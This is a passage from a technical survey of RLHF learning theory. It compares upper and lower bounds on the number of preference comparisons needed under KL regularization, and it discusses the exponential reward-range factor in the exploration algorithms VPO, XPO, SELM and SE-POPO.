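where $B$ is the reward range. The coefficient $D^2$ measures how badly the reference policy covers the responses. If two reward functions differ at some response, the squared difference there is at most $D^2$ times their average squared difference on the reference policy's own responses. (I.e. a small $D^2$ means that a reward model that is accurate on the data is accurate everywhere.) The full expressions also contain the permitted failure probability, inside the logarithm.

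### Why the penalty turns $1/\epsilon^2$ into $1/\epsilon$

A reward model fitted to $n$ comparisons has a squared error of order $1/n$, so its typical error is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Earlier analyses of the regularized problem, such as that of Xiong and colleagues, bounded the policy's shortfall by a coverage factor times the typical error. To bring $1/\sqrt{n}$ down to $\epsilon$, a learner needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ comparisons.

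Zhao and colleagues start from the same reward model, but prove that the shortfall depends on the squared error:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \eta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_f(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

In this formula $\hat r$ is the fitted reward, $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for it, and $\pi_f$ is the best policy for some reward function between $\hat r$ and the true $r$. The right-hand side is of order $\eta/n$, so about $\eta/\epsilon$ comparisons are enough. The square appears because the penalised objective is smooth and its slope is close to zero near the maximum, so a small step away from the best policy lowers the objective very little.

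Suppose the reference policy gives two responses to a prompt equally often. One is better by 0.01, but the reward model scores it 0.01 below the other. Without a penalty, the learned policy always gives the worse response and loses 0.01. With a penalty and $\eta = 10$, the best policy gives the better response 52.5% of the time and the learned policy gives it 47.5%, for a shortfall of 0.0005. If the true and estimated differences are both ten times smaller, the loss without a penalty falls to a tenth, 0.001, and the shortfall with the penalty falls to a hundredth, 0.000005.

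The lower bound changes for the same reason. The hard problem has $M$ equally likely prompts with two responses each, and one response in each pair is better by a small amount $c$. There are $2^M$ ways to choose the better responses, so $\log N$ is about $0.69M$. A learner that can't tell which response is better loses an amount of order $\eta c^2$ with the penalty and $c$ without it. For this loss to be $\epsilon$, $c$ must be about $\sqrt{\epsilon/\eta}$ with the penalty and about $\epsilon$ without it. Detecting a difference of $c$ takes about $1/c^2$ comparisons per prompt, which is $\eta/\epsilon$ with the penalty and $1/\epsilon^2$ without it.

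If the penalty is very weak, the best policy gives the better response almost every time, even when it is only slightly better, and the problem behaves as if it had no penalty. This is why the lower bound is a minimum of two expressions, which cross at $\epsilon = 1/\eta = \beta$. With InstructGPT's $\beta = 0.02$, and ignoring constants, the $1/\epsilon$ rate begins when the permitted error falls below 0.02.

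### What matches and what does not

With $\eta = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the lower bound is the smaller of 10,000 and 1,000,000, per unit of $\log N$. Leaving out constants and the failure probability, the bounds are:

| Reward range $B$ | Unavoidable | Enough: batch from the intermediate policy | Enough: batch from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 27,000 | $272\,D^2$ |
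| 5 | 10,000 | 1.48 million | $14{,}800\,D^2$ |
| 10 | 10,000 | 220 million | $2.2\text{ million} \times D^2$ |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the lower bound is constant while the upper bound grows by a factor of about 8,000. The bounds therefore match in $\epsilon$, $\eta$ and $\log N$ if the reward range is a fixed constant, but they do not match in the reward range itself. The lower bound was unlikely to contain $e^B$, because the rewards in its hard problem differ by less than 1/4. It therefore does not settle whether a better algorithm or a better proof could remove that factor from the upper bound.

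The coverage term has no counterpart in the lower bound either. It drops out only when the reference batch is the smaller of the two, which requires $\epsilon$ below about $1/(\eta D^2)$. For the values in the table, $D^2$ must be below 100. In the hard problem $D^2$ equals the number of prompts, $M$, so with 1,000 prompts the reference batch would be ten times as large as the other batch, and the bounds would match only for $\epsilon$ below 0.0001. Zhao and colleagues state their result for "sufficiently small" $\epsilon$, and how small it must be depends on the coverage.

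The bound is still a real improvement because the coverage term is added to the $1/\epsilon$ term instead of multiplying it. The formula for the shortfall averages the squared error over responses from $\pi_f$, which may be rare under the reference policy. The reference batch only has to make the reward model accurate to within $1/\eta$ everywhere. The intermediate policy then gives every response at least 1/55 as often as $\pi_f$ does, so the second batch measures the errors on the responses $\pi_f$ tends to give. In simulations with five actions, splitting the samples between the two policies gave a much smaller shortfall than drawing them all from the reference policy. Under another definition of coverage, which looks only at policies close to the reference policy, the paper proves only a bound in which coverage multiplies $\eta/\epsilon$.

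Even where the bounds match, their constants are far apart. When people give numerical ratings, the lower-bound proof shows that a learner needs at least $\eta M/(2048\,\epsilon)$ ratings, or about 5 per prompt with $\eta = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$. The constants in the upper-bound proof, with rewards of at most 1, give about 16 million ratings per prompt for the second batch. The bounds therefore match up to a constant factor $K$ of roughly 3 million.

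### Matching bounds for fixed data

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied offline learning without a KL penalty. Their reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and the learner loses reward whenever it picks a response that is not the best one. They analyse a pessimistic algorithm, which lowers the estimated value of a policy if the dataset says little about its responses. Solving their bounds for the number of comparisons gives

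$$\text{enough:}\;\; \frac{d\,\Lambda^2}{\gamma^2\,\epsilon^2}, \qquad \text{unavoidable:}\;\; \frac{d\,\Lambda^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

up to constants and the failure probability. The coefficient $\Lambda$ is large when the best policy's responses have features that the recorded comparisons seldom test. These bounds match in $\epsilon$, $d$ and coverage, so on coverage they are more complete than the later bounds for the regularized problem. They don't match in $\gamma$, which shrinks exponentially as rewards grow. If rewards lie between $-5$ and 5, $1/\gamma^2$ is about 22,600. Zhu and colleagues call the algorithm optimal up to constant factors, which is correct if one counts $\gamma$ as a constant.

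Without pessimism, the usual method of fitting the reward by maximum likelihood and picking the action with the highest estimate can provably fail. On one problem with four actions, it loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. The pessimistic algorithm's loss on the same problem falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Proving that one algorithm is better than another requires both an upper bound on the first algorithm's loss and a lower bound specific to the second, and this result provides both.

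In the same paper, the upper bounds rank two methods in the wrong order. When labellers rank $K$ responses, one can fit the reward to the whole ranking, or split it into pairs and treat these as separate comparisons, as the InstructGPT team did. The guarantee for whole rankings has an extra factor of $K^4$ in the number of samples, which is 6,561 for nine responses, so splitting looks better from the guarantees alone. But large-sample theory shows that fitting the whole ranking has smaller variance, and it also had smaller error in simulations with rankings of four and nine responses. Zhu and colleagues attribute the $K^4$ to a loose proof.

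Matching bounds took longer to establish for offline learning with the KL penalty. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, combined pessimism with the quadratic argument and reached the $1/\epsilon$ rate while requiring the data to cover only the best policy. They also proved that some dependence on this coverage is unavoidable, but their two bounds measure it differently. The lower bound uses $C$, the largest factor by which the best policy raises any response's probability above the reference policy's, while the upper bound uses an average of the $D^2$ kind.

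The effect is clearest when there are only $S$ prompts with $A$ responses each, and every response has its own reward. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work out what the earlier bounds become in this case. The average coverage can be as large as $SAC$, and $\log N$ is about $SA$ in the upper bound but only about $S$ in the lower bound. The earlier bounds therefore differ by a factor of up to $SA^2$, which is 500 with 20 prompts and five responses each, even though both contain the factor $\eta/\epsilon$.

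Ji and colleagues closed this gap from both sides. Up to logarithms, both of their bounds on the number of samples are

$$\min\left(\frac{\eta\, SAC}{\epsilon},\; \frac{SAC}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

which is a match in every parameter, for weak and strong penalties alike. Most of the improvement in the upper bound came without much change to the algorithm. They kept the earlier method and replaced its penalty for uncertainty, which had to allow for a whole class of reward functions at once, with a smaller one for each response. With 20 prompts and five responses, the guarantee improved by a factor of up to 100. Their learner sees noisy ratings, though. Zhao, Ji and colleagues extended their own bounds to comparisons and obtained similar rates, but the complete match is so far a result about ratings.

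Replacing the KL penalty with a different one can remove coverage from the bounds. The KL divergence is one of the $f$-divergences, which average a convex function $f$ of the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the reference policy's. For functions $f$ with enough curvature, Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of order $\eta \log N/(\alpha\epsilon)$, where $\alpha$ measures the curvature, and neither contains a coverage term. With such a penalty, the loss depends on squared errors averaged over the reference policy's responses, which are the ones in the dataset. The new penalty also changes which policy is best, and therefore what it means to be within $\epsilon$ of the best, so this result does not make KL-regularized RLHF any easier.

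### Results that seem to beat a lower bound

A classical theorem shows that worst-case regret in ordinary bandits grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. Several recent papers prove that an RLHF algorithm's regret grows only as $\log T$. Both results are correct because the recent papers measure regret in the objective that includes the penalty. After $t$ rounds, the shortfall in that objective is of order $1/t$, whereas without the penalty it is of order $1/\sqrt{t}$. Over 10,000 rounds, $1/t$ adds up to about 10 and $1/\sqrt{t}$ to about 200.

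A learner can have logarithmic regret of this kind and still lose reward at a steady rate. Suppose one of two responses has a reward 0.1 higher than the other, the reference policy gives them equally often, and $\eta = 10$. The best regularized policy gives the better response 73% of the time. A learner that plays this policy from the start has no regret in the regularized objective, but it gets 0.027 less reward per round than it would by always giving the better response, or 269 less over 10,000 rounds.

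The KL divergence is not essential here. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, prove logarithmic regret for a range of other divergences. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove a bound of order $(\log T)^2$ for any strongly convex penalty, in a model that also allows circular preferences. They need the available responses to cover all $d$ feature directions, and measure how well they do so by a number $C_{\min}$. Their guarantee is the smaller of

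$$\frac{\eta\, d^4 (\log T)^2}{C_{\min}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{d^2\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{C_{\min}}}$$

up to further logarithms. With $d = 10$, $\eta = 10$ and $C_{\min} = 1$, the logarithmic expression becomes the smaller one only after about 500 billion rounds. Until then the guarantee grows as $\sqrt{T}$, as it would have done without the penalty.

#### Greedy sampling

Online algorithms usually need a reason to try responses that look bad, since an unlucky early estimate may otherwise never be corrected. The standard method is optimism, which adds a bonus for responses the learner knows little about. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the bonus is unnecessary when there is a KL penalty. The learner fits a preference or reward model to the comparisons so far and uses the best regularized policy for that model, without a bonus. It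 has logarithmic regret online and needs about $1/\epsilon$ comparisons offline.

A "greedy" learner here keeps trying every response, not just the one with the highest estimated reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal under the objective gives each response between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times as often as the reference policy does.

This also resolves an apparent conflict with the four-action problem of Zhu and colleagues, where acting on the fitted reward fails at any sample size. Their learner picks a single response, and their objective has no penalty. As the penalty weakens, the greedy learner becomes more like theirs and its guarantee worsens. The online regret bound of Wu, Yang and colleagues contains a factor of $e^{\eta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\eta = 10$. At $\eta = 50$, the inverse of InstructGPT's coefficient, it is about $5 \times 10^{21}$,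 too large for the bound to be useful. Because the factor is in an upper bound, it does not prove that greedy sampling is bad with weak penalties. The matching order in $T$ or $\epsilon$ also does not prove that greedy sampling is as good as optimism or pessimism.

#### Bounded regret

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, goes further and proves that total regret stays below a constant however long the learner runs. Offline, the number of comparisons needed grows only as $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

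One difference is the measure of success. Kang's "temperature-zero regret" is the reward one would lose by using the response that the learned reward model ranks highest. It doesn't depend on the probabilities that the policy gives to the other responses. It also excludes losses from the responses that the online algorithm samples to collect feedback, even if real users receive them. A learner can identify the best response long before it can determine whether the regularized policy should give that response 73% or 74% of the time, and only the second task requires $1/\epsilon$ comparisons.

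The other change is the assumption that, under every reward function in the class the learner considers, the best response to almost every prompt beats every alternative by at least some fixed margin. This excludes the classical hard problems, where the differences in reward shrink along with $\epsilon$.

For the 55%-to-45% vote, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of naming the wrong response after $n$ comparisons by $e^{-0.005n}$, which shrinks to a tenth with every 461 further comparisons. The reward difference is 0.2, so the expected loss summed over an endless run is at most about 40. If the difference were 0.02, the same calculation would give 400, and the bound grows without limit as the difference approaches zero.

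Kang defends the margin by arguing that users may not reliably notice arbitrarily small differences. This is reasonable for a short list of distinct candidates, but harder to accept for all the responses a language model might give, since nearly any good answer has another that differs from it only by a comma. Some of the proof's constants also come from a compactness argument, which shows that they exist but not how large they are.

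### Easy problems and hard ones

Instance-dependent bounds take properties of a particular problem, such as its margin, as parameters, so the guarantee improves when the problem is easy. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove such bounds for the algorithm RL-LOW (reinforcement learning with locally optimal weights). Like Zhu and colleagues, they assume a reward that is linear in known features, a fixed dataset and no KL penalty.

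RL-LOW counts how often each response won in each pair in the data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds of winning estimates the difference in reward. For two responses that labellers never compared, the algorithm adds up the differences along a chain of pairs that they did compare. It chooses the weights in this sum separately for each pair to minimize the variance, then returns the response estimated to have a higher reward than every other. If the data contain no such chain, no algorithm is guaranteed to find the best response.

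The hardness of a problem is

$$H = \max_{x,\,i}\; \frac{\gamma_{x,i}}{\Delta_{x,i}^2}, \qquad \gamma_{x,i} = \sum_{\text{compared pairs } p} \frac{w_p^2}{N_p}$$

where $\Delta_{x,i}$ is the amount by which response $i$ to prompt $x$ falls short of the best one, $N_p$ is the share of the dataset spent on pair $p$, and $w_p$ is that pair's weight in the sum. (This $\gamma_{x,i}$ has nothing to do with the $\gamma$ in the bounds of Zhu and colleagues.) With one prompt, two responses and all comparisons between them, $\gamma_{x,i}$ is 1 and $H$ is $1/\Delta^2$, so a difference of 0.2 gives a hardness of 25. If labellers instead compared each of the two responses with a third, spending half the data on each pair, $\gamma_{x,i}$ would be 4 and $H$ would be 100. The maximum means that the single most confusable response sets the hardness of the whole problem.

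For large enough $n$, the expected loss of RL-LOW is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{n}{C_{\text{up}}\, H}\right)$$

Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound. For each problem of hardness $H$ in a certain set, there is a second problem, with hardness between $H$ and $8H$, such that any algorithm's expected losses on the two add up to at least $\exp(-n/(C_{\text{lo}} H))$. The set includes problems of every hardness, but only ones whose most confusable response is at least four times as hard as any other. The bound needs two problems for the same reason as the two-point argument. The upper and lower bounds both give a number of comparisons of order $H\log(1/\epsilon)$, so they match in $H$ and $\epsilon$, with constants that depend on the reward range.

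How can the loss fall exponentially when Zhu and colleagues prove that it can't fall faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$? The answer lies in what one fixes first. An instance-dependent bound fixes the problem and then lets the dataset grow. A minimax bound fixes the size of the dataset and then looks for the worst problem of that size. For a majority vote between two responses, the expected losses are roughly as follows:

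| Reward difference | 100 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.00000003 |
| Worst case | 0.034 (at 0.15) | 0.0034 (at 0.015) |

With 100 times as much data, the worst-case loss falls to a tenth, exactly matching the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate, but the worst case is now a different problem. At a fixed difference of 0.1, the loss falls by a factor of about a million. At a difference of 0.001, it barely changes because the learner is still close to guessing, though a wrong guess there causes almost no loss.

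A minimax match therefore doesn't show how well an algorithm does on easy problems, where two algorithms that both achieve it can perform very differently. For example, suppose a variant of the majority vote names the losing response with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$. If rewards differ by at most 1, this change adds at most $1/\sqrt{n}$ to the loss, so the variant also matches the minimax bound in $n$. With 10,000 comparisons and a reward difference of 0.1, however, it loses about 0.001, roughly 30,000 times the loss of the plain vote. This difference matters a great deal to someone whose prompts mostly have one clearly better answer.

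Chen and Tan's results do not establish that RL-LOW is better than the pessimistic algorithm on easy problems. They explain that they did not prove an exponential bound for the pessimistic algorithm because it takes the permitted failure probability as an input, and getting an exponentially small expected loss would require setting that probability using $H$, which is not known beforehand. This makes the existing guarantee hard to extend, but it does not give a lower bound on the algorithm's loss. In the worst case, they convert the older guarantee to an average loss of order $\sqrt{\log n / n}$ and improve it to $1/\sqrt{n}$, a factor of about 3 at 10,000 comparisons. This also compares two upper bounds, so the pessimistic algorithm may already do as well.

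## The exponential dependence on the reward range

The upper bound of Zhao and colleagues contains a factor of $e^B$, where $B$ is the reward range, and their lower bound does not. Bounds for online RLHF often contain even larger exponentials, which could come from the problem itself, from the algorithms or from loose proofs. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm whose bound grows only polynomially with the reward range. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that certain earlier ways of choosing comparisons can take exponentially long. These results narrow the gap between the upper and lower bounds but do not close it.

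In what follows, $R$ is the reward range, the largest difference in reward between two responses.

### What a lopsided comparison reveals

Suppose the reference policy gives a response with reward 0, and the learner has found two better ones, with rewards 5 and 6. These beat the reference response 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. If labellers compare each of them with the reference response 100 times, there is a 40% chance that neither ever loses, and then there is no reason in the data to prefer one to the other. Even in 10,000 comparisons each, they would lose only about 67 and 25 times.

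If labellers instead compare the two good responses with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, and a majority vote over 11 comparisons identifies it with less than a 5% chance of error. Measured by the KL divergence, as in the two-point argument, a direct comparison gives about 220 times as much information about which of the two is better as a comparison with the reference response. This ratio grows as $e^R$ and is about 32,000 for rewards of 10 and 11.

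Chen and colleagues trace the exponential factor in the proofs to the same flat part of the Bradley–Terry curve. The proofs first bound the error in the predicted winning probabilities, then divide by the slope of the curve to bound the error in reward. The slope is 1/4 where the rewards are equal and about 1/22,000 where they differ by 10. At a difference of 10, an error of 0.0000045 in the winning probability corresponds to an error of 0.1 in the reward.

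This conversion somewhat exaggerates the problem. If the error in reward after $n$ comparisons is $e^R/\sqrt{n}$, the learner needs a number of comparisons proportional to $e^{2R}$. But when a response wins 99.995% of the time, the outcomes vary very little, and accounting for this reduces the number needed to one proportional to $e^R$. The shape of the curve therefore does not explain exponents above $R$ in the number of comparisons.

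### Three optimistic algorithms

Three algorithms from 2024 add optimism to online DPO. In each round they fit a reward function to the comparisons so far, with a bonus for reward functions that promise a lot:

$$r_{t+1} = \arg\min_{r}\;\big\{\,\ell_t(r) - \alpha\, J^*(r)\,\big\}$$

Here $\ell_t(r)$ is the usual loss on the recorded choices, $J^*(r)$ is the highest KL-regularized reward that any policy could get if $r$ were true, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Among reward functions that fit the data about equally well, the learner picks one under which some response is very good, and its next policy tries that response. If the response isn't good, the new comparisons show it. As in DPO, the exact solution for the best policy removes the need for a separate reward model, and the bonus becomes one extra term in the loss.

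Comparisons do not fix the absolute level of the reward, so the learner could increase $J^*(r)$ just by adding a constant to every reward. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) prevents this in its algorithm, VPO, by setting the average reward of a fixed calibration policy to zero. The bonus then measures only improvement over the calibration policy. VPO draws both responses in each round from its current policy.

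Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) introduced XPO in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. XPO draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. Xie and colleagues explain that drawing both from the current policy can prevent proper exploration when the penalty is weak, even if the reference policy has good coverage. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced SELM in *Self-Exploring Language Models*. Their proof technique comes from Xie and colleagues, and the algorithm they analyse is closer to XPO than to the one they run in their experiments.

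The papers measure the range of the rewards in different ways, so their exponents are not directly comparable. For VPO, $C$ bounds the length of the vector of reward weights, so the reward range is at most $2C$. For XPO, $R$ is the reward range itself. Zhang and colleagues also use the symbol $R_{\max}$, but for a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. It appears as $L$ in the table. In the best policy, the logarithms for two responses differ by their reward difference divided by $\beta$, so $L$ is at least $R/(2\beta)$.

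| Algorithm | Factor in the published bound | Factor in the number of comparisons | With $R = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | $e^{2C + C/\beta}$ in the regret | $e^{4C + 2C/\beta}$ | at least $10^{26}$ |
| XPO | $e^{2R}$ in the final shortfall | $e^{4R}$ | $5 \times 10^{8}$ |
| SELM | $\sqrt{e^{2L}}$ in the regret | $e^{2L}$ | at least $5 \times 10^{21}$ |

All three bounds have the usual $\sqrt{T}$ regret or $1/\sqrt{T}$ shortfall, so the exponents double when one solves for the number of comparisons. XPO's bound has the advantage that $1/\beta$ does not appear in its exponent, but its coverage coefficient can itself be exponential in $1/\beta$ unless one assumes more about the policies than Xie and colleagues do. In their discussion of the theorem, they give the number of episodes as $C_{\text{cov}} \log|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$ up to logarithms, where $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the coverage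 coefficient and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies. This expression omits the factor of $e^{4R}$, which is about 500 million for $R = 5$.

### Is the factor intrinsic?

In a footnote to their May 2024 preprint, Xie and colleagues call the exponential dependence "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and add that all earlier guarantees have it. They give no lower bound to support this. Chen and colleagues credit them with raising an open problem and conjecturing that the dependence might be unavoidable. However, the footnote is worded as a statement of fact, and the preprint does not list the question among its future directions.

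The presence of the exponential factor in every known upper bound is weak evidence that it is necessary, because the proofs all convert winning probabilities to rewards in the same way. A simple method avoids the factor for a small bandit. Suppose there are three responses. Labellers compare each pair 500 times, and the method returns a response that wins at least 44% of its comparisons with each of the others. With at least 95% probability, such a response exists and its reward is within 0.5 of the best. This takes 1,500 comparisons whether the reward range is 1 or 100. A very bad response loses nearly all its comparisons with the best one, so the method can reject it without estimating exactly how bad it is.

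The Bradley–Terry model therefore doesn't by itself make the sample complexity exponential in the reward range when the learner only has to find a good response. But a language model has far too many possible responses to compare every pair, so the learner has to generalise from the responses it has seen to the ones it hasn't. Avoiding the exponential dependence is harder in that setting.

### SE-POPO

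The algorithm of Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO (Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization), runs in stages. In each comparison, one response comes from the policy being trained and the other from the sampler, a policy that stays fixed throughout the stage. The sampler is the reference policy in the first stage and the policy the previous stage produced in every later stage.

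The bonus is different too. VPO and XPO favour reward functions that promise a high reward, while SE-POPO favours those that promise a high probability of beating the sampler. Accordingly, Chen and colleagues first bound a preference regret within each stage:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\Big[P(y^* \succ y') - P(y_t \succ y')\Big]$$

where $y^*$ is the best response, $y_t$ comes from the current policy and $y'$ from the sampler. They prove that this is at most of order $\sqrt{dT\log(N/\delta)}$, up to logarithms and a term for the KL penalty. Here $N$ is the number of reward functions in the class and $d$ the number of features that describe the preferences. No exponential appears, because there has been no conversion to rewards yet.

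The conversion comes in a lemma. If $y$ is at most 1 better than the sampler's response $y'$, then

$$r(y^*) - r(y) \;\le\; 20R\,\Big[P(y^*\succ y') - P(y\succ y')\Big]$$

The proof uses the fact that, under the condition, $y$ wins at most 73.1% of its comparisons with $y'$. If the best response wins at least 80%, the two probabilities differ by more than 0.05, so the right-hand side exceeds $R$, the largest possible difference in reward. The probabilities also differ by more than 0.05 if $y$ wins less than 45%, since the best response wins at least half the time. In every other case, both responses lie on the steep part of the curve, where a difference in reward produces a proportionate difference in winning probability.

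The lemma is useful only when the sampler is good enough to satisfy the lemma's condition, and at first it usually isn't. But even a bad sampler lets the learner improve by a fixed amount. Suppose the sampler's responses have reward 0 and the best response has reward 10. The best response wins nearly every comparison with the sampler's, so a new policy with low preference regret must win nearly every one too. A policy whose response wins 90% of the time already has a reward 2.2 higher than the sampler's. It may still be far from the best, but it is a better sampler for the next stage. Chen and colleagues prove that after $k$ stages the sampler's response is, for nearly all prompts, within $\max(R-k, 1)$ of the best, so about $R$ stages are enough.

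The total number of comparisons is, up to logarithms, of order

$$\frac{d\,R^7 \log (N/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

The final shortfall gains a factor of $R$ from each of three sources: the lemma, the accumulation of errors over $R$ stages, and the loss of up to $R$ on prompts where the sampler is still bad. With $T$ comparisons per stage, the shortfall is therefore of order $R^3/\sqrt{T}$. Holding it at a fixed level requires $T$ proportional to $R^6$, so the total over $R$ stages is proportional to $R^7$.

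#### What the bound assumes

The theorem measures the loss in reward alone, without the KL penalty, and requires $\beta$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. With a million comparisons per stage, $1/\sqrt{T}$ is 0.001, a twentieth of the coefficient used for InstructGPT. The theorem also requires the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference policy to be bounded. This condition is mild, because the divergence grows only logarithmically as the best response becomes rarer under the reference policy. If the best policy always gives one response that the reference policy gives once in a million samples, the divergence is 13.8.

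Chen and colleagues make a stronger assumption about preferences, that each winning probability is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and the two responses. Because the Bradley–Terry curve is nonlinear, a reward that is a weighted sum of a few features does not in general give preferences of this form. In a bandit with $A$ responses, one can give every pair its own feature, up to normalisation, which makes $d$ about $A^2$ and independent of $R$. For richer problems, they replace $d$ with a general measure of how hard the preferences are to learn, but they do not show how that measure depends on $R$ when the rewards are linear. The bound is polynomial in $R$ only if the measure does not grow exponentially in $R$.

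#### When a seventh power is better than an exponential

For small reward ranges, $R^7$ is larger than some of the exponentials it is supposed to improve on:

| $R$ | $R^7$ | $e^{R}$ | $e^{2R}$ | $e^{4R}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78,000 | 148 | 22,000 | $4.9 \times 10^{8}$ |
| 10 | 10 million | 22,000 | $4.9 \times 10^{8}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 20 | $1.3 \times 10^{9}$ | $4.9 \times 10^{8}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{34}$ |
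| 30 | $2.2 \times 10^{10}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{13}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{52}$ |

$R^7$ stays below $e^R$ once $R$ exceeds about 21.5, and below $e^{2R}$ once $R$ exceeds about 6.6. It is below XPO's $e^{4R}$ at every $R$. These crossing points leave out all constants, which matter here. The 20 in the lemma becomes 400 in the number of comparisons, which by itself would move the first crossing from 21.5 to about 30 and the second from 6.6 to about 11.6.

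Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 21.5 means that the worse response wins about one comparison in 2 billion, and a difference of 6.6 means that it wins about one in 740. Chen and colleagues have in mind questions with a single correct answer, where the preference for that answer should approach certainty. But such extreme rates may never appear in data from human labellers. If a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, no response can win more than 95% of its comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of only 2.9.

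Chen and colleagues conclude that their guarantee dominates those of earlier exploration algorithms. This is correct for XPO with respect to $R$, but both guarantees are only upper bounds, proved under different assumptions. Chen and colleagues also argue informally that the exponential dependence is a real limitation of the older algorithms, and not just a result of weak analysis, because comparisons with a poor sampler carry so little information. Li and Yan later proved this limitation for two sampling schemes.

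### Problems on which the older schemes fail

#### Both responses from the current policy

Li and Yan's first example, for VPO, has three responses and no prompts. Response $a_0$ has reward 1, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ have reward 0. The reference and initial policies are both uniform over the responses. The calibration policy chooses $a_0$ with probability greater than 1/2 and splits the remaining probability equally between $a_1$ and $a_2$. The learner is given only the bounds on the rewards, 0 and $r_{\max}$.

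In the first round, the chance that neither sampled response is $a_0$ is $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$. When this happens, the only data are about $a_1$ and $a_2$, and nothing limits how much better than $a_0$ they might be. Since the bonus rewards improvement over the calibration policy, which mostly gives $a_0$, the most optimistic fit sets the reward of $a_0$ to 0 and that of the better-looking alternative to $r_{\max}$. The next policy then gives $a_0$ with probability at most

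$$\frac{1}{2 + e^{r_{\max}/\beta}}$$

which is about 1 in 22,000 when $r_{\max}/\beta = 10$. So the next comparison almost certainly leaves out $a_0$ as well, and the learner goes on comparing $a_1$ with $a_2$. It is optimistic because it doesn't know how they compare with $a_0$, yet the comparisons it asks for can't tell it.

The result is that, for every bonus size $\alpha$ and whenever $r_{\max}/\beta$ is at least 3, VPO's policy falls short by at least 1/2 in every round after the first up to round

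$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$$

with probability at least $4/(9e)$, or about 16%. For a ratio of 10 this is about 11,000 rounds, and for a ratio of 20 about 240 million. Comparing every pair 500 times would find $a_0$ in 1,500 comparisons with at least 95% probability.

The true rewards in this example differ by only 1. The exponent contains the reward range that the learner allows for, divided by the penalty coefficient, so a weak penalty alone can make it large. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and InstructGPT's $\beta = 0.02$, the ratio is 50 and the number of rounds is $2.6 \times 10^{21}$. VPO's upper bound also has $1/\beta$ in its exponent, and the example proves that some such dependence exists for the calibration policies it covers. It does not cover the reference policy, which Mei and colleagues used as the calibration policy in their own bandit simulations. Li and Yan's proof needs a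 calibration policy that gives $a_0$ more than half the time, and the reference policy in their example gives it a third of the time.

#### One response from the reference policy

An obvious fix is to draw one response from the current policy and the other from the calibration policy, so that the learner tests what it is optimistic about. Li and Yan observe that XPO and SELM can be viewed as doing this, with the reference policy as the calibration policy. Their second example shows how this approach can fail.

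Now $a_0$ has reward 0, $a_1$ has reward $r_{\max}$ and $a_2$ has reward $r_{\max}-2$. The reference policy samples $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/\kappa$ each, where $\kappa$ is at least 4, and otherwise samples $a_0$. If $\kappa$ is large, nearly every comparison includes $a_0$. With $r_{\max} = 10$, $a_1$ beats $a_0$ 99.995% of the time and $a_2$ beats it 99.97% of the time. Until $a_0$ wins a comparison, the optimistic fit assigns $a_1$ and $a_2$ the same reward, $r_{\max}$, and the resulting policy samples them equally often. With $\beta = 0.1$, the regret is about 0.93 per round.

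Li and Yan prove a shortfall of at least 0.01 in every round after the first up to round

$$\min\Big(\kappa,\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{r_{\max}}\Big)$$

with probability at least 1/64, for every initial policy and every $\alpha$, if $\beta \le 1$ and $\kappa \le e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$. The probability is the product of a chance of at least 1/16 that the reference policy supplies $a_0$ every time and a chance of at least 1/4 that $a_0$ then never wins.

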